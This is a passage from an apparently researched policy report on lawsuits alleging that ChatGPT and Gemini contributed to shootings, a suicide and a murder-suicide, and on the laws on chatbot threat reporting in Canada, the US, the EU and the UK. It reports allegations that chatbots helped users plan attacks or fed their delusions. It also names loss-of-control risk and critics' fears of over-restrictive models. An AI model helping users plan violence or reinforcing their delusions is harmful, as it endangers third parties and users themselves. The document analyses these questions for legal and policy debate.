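Joshi sued in the federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026. She alleges negligence, gross negligence and wrongful death, in addition to the product claims and negligent entrustment, and she accuses the alleged gunman of battery. She says his conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to see that he was about to hurt people, and that ChatGPT either failed to connect the conversations or was never designed to. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, denied wrongdoing.

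Her theory is that nobody at OpenAI looked at the conversations, and that a safe product would have made somebody look. In Tumbler Ridge, the claim is that staff reviewed the conversations and kept quiet. Her case would be harder to win under the narrow duty Lior proposes, but it may be stronger as a claim of defective design, because the lack of a warning system can be a defect even if nobody knew about the danger.

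OpenAI has moved to dismiss the case, arguing that it did not foresee the shooting and had no duty to warn, Law360 reports. Its defence also invokes free speech, but Joshi responds that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. No ruling on the motion has been reported.

A survivor of the FSU shooting also sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Two more plaintiffs have sued in the same federal court, and both complaints name Altman personally (Mall, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*; Askins, *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*). One judge's decision about duty could influence all of these cases, though it would not bind judges elsewhere.

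### Gavalas and the other suits

Jonathan Gavalas's father is suing Google in strict liability and negligence, both for defective design and failure to warn. Because his son used Gemini himself, and companies ordinarily owe a duty of care to their customers, the father doesn't have to show that Google owed a duty to strangers. The harder issue is causation, because courts have traditionally treated suicide, like a crime, as an act that can break the causal chain.

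Lior uses the case to argue for a duty to protect users too. She thinks 38 flags in five weeks could support a claim that Google should have restricted the account or alerted someone, perhaps an emergency contact the user had chosen in advance. Google points to Gemini's hotline referrals, but it had not filed an answer in court by April 2026, so the court had not ruled on any of these theories. Since nobody was hurt at the storage centre, even a complete victory for the family would do little to establish what Google would have owed a driver injured there.

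The estates of Suzanne Adams and her son have each sued OpenAI, hers in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI argued that the family was shopping for a favourable court. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He ruled that the two cases could run side by side, but did not decide whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing. Her estate's claim matters more for third parties, because she wasn't using the chatbot.

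The State of Florida has sued OpenAI and Altman under consumer-protection law. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). A state enforcing such a law doesn't need to prove that the company owed a duty to a particular victim, so it might win without settling whether that duty exists, the question that matters most to the families.

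No reported decision has settled whether a chatbot company owes a duty to someone its user attacks, or whether it must call the police when its staff believe a user is dangerous. No court has decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's advice to an attacker, or found that such advice legally caused a death. The rulings on free speech and product liability in the Character.AI case are the nearest guide, but the court made them before hearing any evidence, and they concerned a boy who had used the chatbot himself.

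## What laws and regulators require

Courts are considering whether existing law makes chatbot companies responsible for their users' violence. Most of the new duties legislatures have written so far concern users who may kill themselves or disasters that could kill dozens of people, and neither kind usually covers an ordinary shooting or stabbing. No law in the table clearly requires a chatbot company to tell the police about a user who may hurt someone. The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest, but it may not apply to chatbots.

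The table shows the main measures as of early December 2026. Where a penalty has two figures, the higher one applies.

| Measure and status | Covers | Trigger | Required action | Penalty | Protects third parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Bill C-34: in committee | Large or risky chatbot services | User expresses intent to kill or seriously hurt himself or others | Interrupt the chat and direct him to a human crisis service | Up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue; more for offences | Indirectly |
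| California, SB 243: in force | Companion chatbots | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Refer him to a crisis service; publish the procedure | $1,000 per violation or actual damages | No |
| New York, AI companion law: in force | Companion chatbots | Same | Detect the danger and refer him to a crisis service | Up to $15,000 a day | No |
| California, SB 53: in force | Developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident | Publish a safety framework; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Only in catastrophes |
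| New York, RAISE Act: from January 2027 | Same | Similar | Similar | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Only in catastrophes |
| EU, AI Act: in force for these models | General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Large-scale risk, or a serious incident such as a death | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Partly |
| EU, Digital Services Act: in force | Services that host users' information | Suspicion of a crime that threatens life or safety | Promptly inform the authorities | Up to 6% of turnover | Yes, where it applies |
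| UK, Online Safety Act: in force | Services for sharing content or searching | Risk of illegal content | Assess and reduce the risk | Up to £18 million or 10% of revenue | Partly |

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Canadian law allows a company to report a dangerous user but does not require it to. The federal privacy statute lets a company disclose a user's information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, or when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a crime is about to happen. Privacy law was therefore probably not the main obstacle to a referral in June 2025.

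Two weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the minister responsible to include chatbots in a planned online harms law. The government did this in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, introduced on 10 June. Under section 51, when a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot must "immediately interrupt" the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a direct response to the shooting.

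The clause does not require the danger to be imminent, unlike the rule OpenAI applied in 2025. If the shooter did write that she was going to attack a mall, the clause would have required ChatGPT to stop and offer her a person to talk to. But it would not cover someone who asked about weapons and opening hours without stating a purpose. It also depends on crisis services, most of which exist for people at risk of suicide and may have little experience with someone who wants to kill others. A crisis worker might talk the user out of an attack or call the police, but the chatbot company would not have to warn anyone.

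The bill covers chatbots "capable" of simulating a lasting human-like relationship. Michael Geist's *Everything All At Once* (2026) argues that this would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because the test is what a chatbot can do rather than what it is for. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026), a service must also either have a minimum number of users, which later regulations will set, or pose a significant risk of harm. The bill leaves out the private messaging features of social networks, so it would cover a threat typed to a chatbot but not the same threat sent privately to a friend.

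Hannaford (2026), writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian advocacy group, objects that no system can find these threats without examining every conversation, and expects people to avoid sensitive subjects as a result. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, however, services would not have to monitor proactively for all harmful content. A chatbot already has to process every message to answer it, so it could recognise a threat and interrupt without showing the conversation to anyone. Privacy suffers more if the company stores the result or sends it to a reviewer. Section 51 requires neither, but a company facing a large fine may want records to prove that it complied.

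A fine of 3 percent of revenue would be C$1.2 billion for a company with revenue of C$40 billion, and DLA Piper notes that each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company can defend itself by showing that it took proper care.

### Disclosure instead of mandatory reporting

The bill requires each company to publish a digital safety plan that describes "the criteria and processes, if any" it uses to decide when to notify police, but it does not require companies to notify them. Freezenet's *An Analysis of Bill C-34* reproduces the social media version of this requirement, under which the plan must also give the number of notifications, the name of each police force notified and the circumstances. Geist describes much the same disclosures as part of the bill's response to pressure for mandatory reporting after Tumbler Ridge.

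The public would learn far more from these disclosures than from OpenAI's single figure of more than 200 referrals in a quarter. The disclosures would not show how many of the reported users were dangerous, unless later regulations required it. The words "if any" also leave a large gap, because a company with no procedure could apparently comply by admitting that it had none.

The new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP. Guidelines are weaker than a legal duty, but after an attack, a company that had ignored them would find its decision much harder to defend.

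British Columbia's Attorney General, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of the province's request for "a clear national reporting threshold" (Government of British Columbia, 2026). The bill requires a later review to consider mandatory reporting. Geist describes this as a five-year review, while DLA Piper reads the bill as requiring a review of the whole Act within three years and every five years after that.

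None of this is law yet. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), Geist reports that the Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that by 5 December one day of testimony remained, with amendments to follow in the new year. The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can pass the bill in the form they choose. DLA Piper expects some duties will still take years to come into force, because so much depends on unwritten regulations.

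### American laws on companions and catastrophes

California's SB 243 and New York's AI companion law cover chatbots that can keep up a relationship with a user. Both require a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts or self-harm, but not one for threats against other people. Geist says the chatbot duties in the Canadian bill follow these two laws, but the bill goes further on threats against others.

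The American laws might incidentally help a third party. If a man tells a chatbot that he will kill his family and then himself, his mention of suicide triggers the duty to show him details of a crisis service. If he mentions only killing his family, neither law requires the chatbot to show them. Starting in July 2027, California will also require operators to report how many crisis referrals they make each year, but the reports will go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention and will not include the number of threats to others.

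The frontier laws, which cover the most powerful models, aim to protect people other than the user, but only from very large-scale harm. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

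The Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University shootings fail the first test because too few people died or were injured. An attack on the scale of Christchurch, where a gunman murdered 51 people, would pass the first test but fail the second if the attacker had used a chatbot only to choose weapons and targets. Repealing the casualty threshold alone would therefore not bring ordinary shootings under the law.

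SB 53 requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours of discovering that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But "critical safety incident" covers events such as a catastrophe that has caused harm, or a death caused by the theft of a model or loss of control over one, so it does not include one user's threat to shoot his classmates. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state.

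### Congress and the attorneys general

Federal bills have also focused on children who use chatbots. The Office of Senator John Curtis' *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) summarises a proposal by Curtis and Senator Adam Schiff for annual independent safety audits, incident reporting and a notification when a child "faces an imminent risk of serious harm". The notification might alert a parent to a suicidal child, but the summary does not mention children who threaten others.

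The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would protect some people other than the chatbot's user. It would allow fines of up to $100,000 against a company that knowingly or recklessly offers a chatbot that encourages suicide, self-injury or "imminent physical or sexual violence". That could cover a chatbot that urged a user to beat up a politician. The act would be harder to apply to a chatbot that calmly answered a question about a weapon, because giving information doesn't necessarily encourage violence.

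State attorneys general can act without waiting for a chatbot law. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to the main companies demanding better protection against sycophantic and delusional replies. The letter could make it harder for the companies to claim later that they did not know of the danger, though it created no new duty.

Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law, which allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Such laws punish unfair or misleading business practices, so a state may win by showing that a company promised more safety than it delivered. A victory could force changes that protect third parties, but companies would still not know when they should call the police.

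### The European Union

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to inform the authorities promptly if it learns of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened or is likely to happen. This threshold is much lower than "credible and imminent". In Europe, the fears that some OpenAI employees reportedly had about the Tumbler Ridge shooter might be enough to trigger the duty.

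It is uncertain whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A chatbot company stores conversations so that users can return to them, which seems to fit. But the company's chatbot also writes part of each conversation, and a court might decide that storage is only incidental to the service. Classifying a chatbot as a search engine would not bring it under Article 18, which applies only to hosting. The Act also forbids any general obligation to monitor users, so the duty to report what a company finds does not require it to search users' conversations.

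The AI Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm to that person or to others. A chatbot that deceived a user into believing he had to attack a truck might break this rule, which carries penalties of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover. But the ban would not cover a truthful answer about when a building is busiest, because such an answer is neither manipulative nor deceptive.

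Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act counts an incident as serious if an AI system's malfunction leads, even indirectly, to one person's death, so this duty has no threshold like California's 50 people. However, developers report to a regulator after the death, so the report could help prevent a second attack of the same kind but not the first.

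Before an incident, these developers must assess systemic risks, meaning risks that spread on a large scale. The EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with this duty lists four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Help with planning a shooting is not on the list, though a developer could identify it as an additional systemic risk.

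General criminal law may matter more in some countries. In Germany, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder while it can still be prevented must tell the authorities or the person in danger, and can go to prison for failing to. The rule covers more than therapists and technology companies, so it could apply to a reviewer in Germany who read a convincing plan. It would not apply if only a classifier had processed the plan, because processing by software does not count as learning of a crime under the law.

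### The United Kingdom

The Online Safety Act covers services that let users share content with each other and services that search the web. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that a chatbot falls under the Act if, for example, users can share its output on the service or it searches several websites. A private conversation with a chatbot that has neither feature may fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government announced that it would close this gap by applying the rules on illegal content to all chatbots.

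Those rules cover terrorism and threats to kill, so they also protect people outside the conversation. They require a service to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. But asking about the best weapon for a beginner is not illegal, and answering honestly usually isn't either. The Act requires services to report child sexual exploitation to the National Crime Agency, but it does not require them to report plans to attack someone.

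Britain makes it a crime to withhold, without a reasonable excuse, information that a person knows or believes might help prevent an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is ten years. Terrorism must involve a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so the law might cover a reviewer who read a neo-Nazi's plan but not one who read a pupil's plan to take revenge on his school, even if the victims would be in the same danger.

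### What government testers look for

Government testing of new models leaves a similar gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements with the major developers to examine their models before release. Researchers at Tech Against Terrorism point out that these agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not terrorist planning as such. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for voluntary review before release and a classified benchmark, but the benchmark is for advanced cyber capabilities.

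The American centre and its British counterpart showed the same emphasis in July, when they assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, four days before its planned release. Their joint report was about its cyber capabilities. The assessment was one of the last chances to find other dangers before anyone could download and alter the model.

The existing tests cover some terrorism, such as chemical attacks, but not help with choosing targets, timing an attack, avoiding the police or using ordinary weapons. Governments have a good reason to start with weapons that could kill thousands of people. However, testing what information a model can provide may not show what it would tell someone who has announced a terrorist purpose, or whether it would encourage them.

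The Government Accountability Office's exercise in April showed that public investigators can safely test whether chatbots help plan attacks, but it covered only products already in use. Adding similar tests to the agreements would let developers fix failures before release. The agreements are voluntary, so this would not help with companies that refuse to take part.

### Requiring a call to the police

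Legislators who want to close the gap could require companies to make a referral whenever the danger passes a set threshold. Sharma argues that self-regulation is not keeping people safe and that companies need "clear, enforceable expectations". A common rule would also keep any company from losing customers because it was the only one to report them, and executives with a reputation to protect would no longer choose the threshold.

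In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), Lior says the narrow duty she proposes would begin only after a flag and human review. Under that duty, she adds, courts could ask whether the company knew of a danger and did enough about it, instead of having to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

Geist answers that forcing companies to report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage corporate surveillance. Hannaford also objects on constitutional grounds, because the police could receive messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. He cites *R. v. Marakah* (2017), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that people can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in text messages they sent to someone else's phone.

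The constitutional objection is stronger against a duty to search than against a duty to report. If the state orders a company to read everyone's messages for signs of crime, a court may well treat the company's searches as the state's own. American law on child abuse images avoids this problem by requiring providers to report what they find but not to look for it. If the same rule applied to threats, a company could escape the duty by monitoring less, which is the problem that worries Lior. Requiring companies to publish how they detect threats, as the Canadian bill partly does, would make reduced monitoring harder to hide.

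### Permission to report, with immunity

A law can allow companies to report conversations to the police, rather than require it, and protect them from being sued for doing so. If the US Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, its emergency exception already permits companies to report. The main advantage of this approach is that the people who have read a conversation can decide whether to report it, rather than having to send the police every case that meets a legal test.

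Sammy's Law, an American bill, covers software that parents use to monitor their children's social media. Its sponsors, including Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz, want parents to learn of dangers in time to act. The bill would also let the software companies disclose serious and imminent threats. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that this permission would become a duty in practice, because companies would fear negligence suits over unreported threats and so would report anything that might be serious, often to the police.

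The criticism applies to chatbots too if the immunity covers only reports. A company would then face no penalty for reporting a harmless novelist but could lose a lawsuit for failing to report a murderer. Protecting reasonable decisions not to report would correct this imbalance, but it would also bar the claims that the Tumbler Ridge families are now making. A compromise would protect a decision only if trained people made it promptly, under published criteria, and recorded their reasons.

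### A central body that screens reports

Companies could send their reports to a specialist office, which would pass on only the serious ones. In the United States, reports of child abuse images similarly go to a national clearinghouse. Germany has an office in its federal criminal police that checks reports of illegal online content, tries to identify the author and forwards cases to the local police. It also receives reports under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act.

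Such an office could combine facts that no company has. Suppose that one in twelve of the users reported to it is planning an attack, as in the earlier example, and that half of the planners but only one in twenty of the harmless users have a police record involving violence or weapons. For a user with such a record, the odds become

(1 ÷ 11) × (0.5 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.91

or about a 48 percent chance that he is planning an attack. For a user without one, the chance falls to about one in 22. The office could then send officers to the first user quickly and make more discreet enquiries about the second. It should not dismiss the second, because half of the planners in this example have no record.

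Christine Lambrecht, then Germany's justice minister, promoted mandatory reports to the federal police as a way to prosecute people who threaten others online. Google sued in 2021, objecting that the police would receive users' data before anyone had established that a crime had occurred. A court in Cologne ruled partly in Google's favour the next year because of a conflict with EU law. A civilian office that withheld names from the police until it had judged a threat serious would address much of Google's objection. It would still accumulate sensitive records of people's most disturbing conversations, so it would need strict limits on how long it kept them. It would also need staff at night, because some reports could concern attacks planned for the next morning.

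### Required tests with published results

Required testing aims to prevent chatbots from helping people plan violence. Tech Against Terrorism wants specialists to test models for terrorist misuse before release and publish the results, with separate scores for how readily a model helps and how much that help adds to what the user could already do. It also wants developers of open-weight models to try removing their own safeguards and report what happens. These tests don't require anyone to read private conversations, and they are among the few measures that can work for a model running on someone's own computer.

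Critics worry that companies would restrict their models too much to get good scores. Hannaford expects unclear standards and severe penalties to lead to "sanitized models" and less access to information. According to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* (2026), the Canadian Civil Liberties Association warns that platforms trying to avoid fines could suppress lawful expression. A regulator could partly address this criticism by requiring companies to publish how often their models refuse harmless requests as well as how often they help with harmful ones.

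DLA Piper warns that published Canadian safety plans could become "a roadmap for enforcement or class actions" if the measures they describe prove inadequate. That gives companies a reason to improve their safeguards, but also to describe them as vaguely as the law allows. A regulator that wants useful results would therefore have to specify the tests and figures itself.
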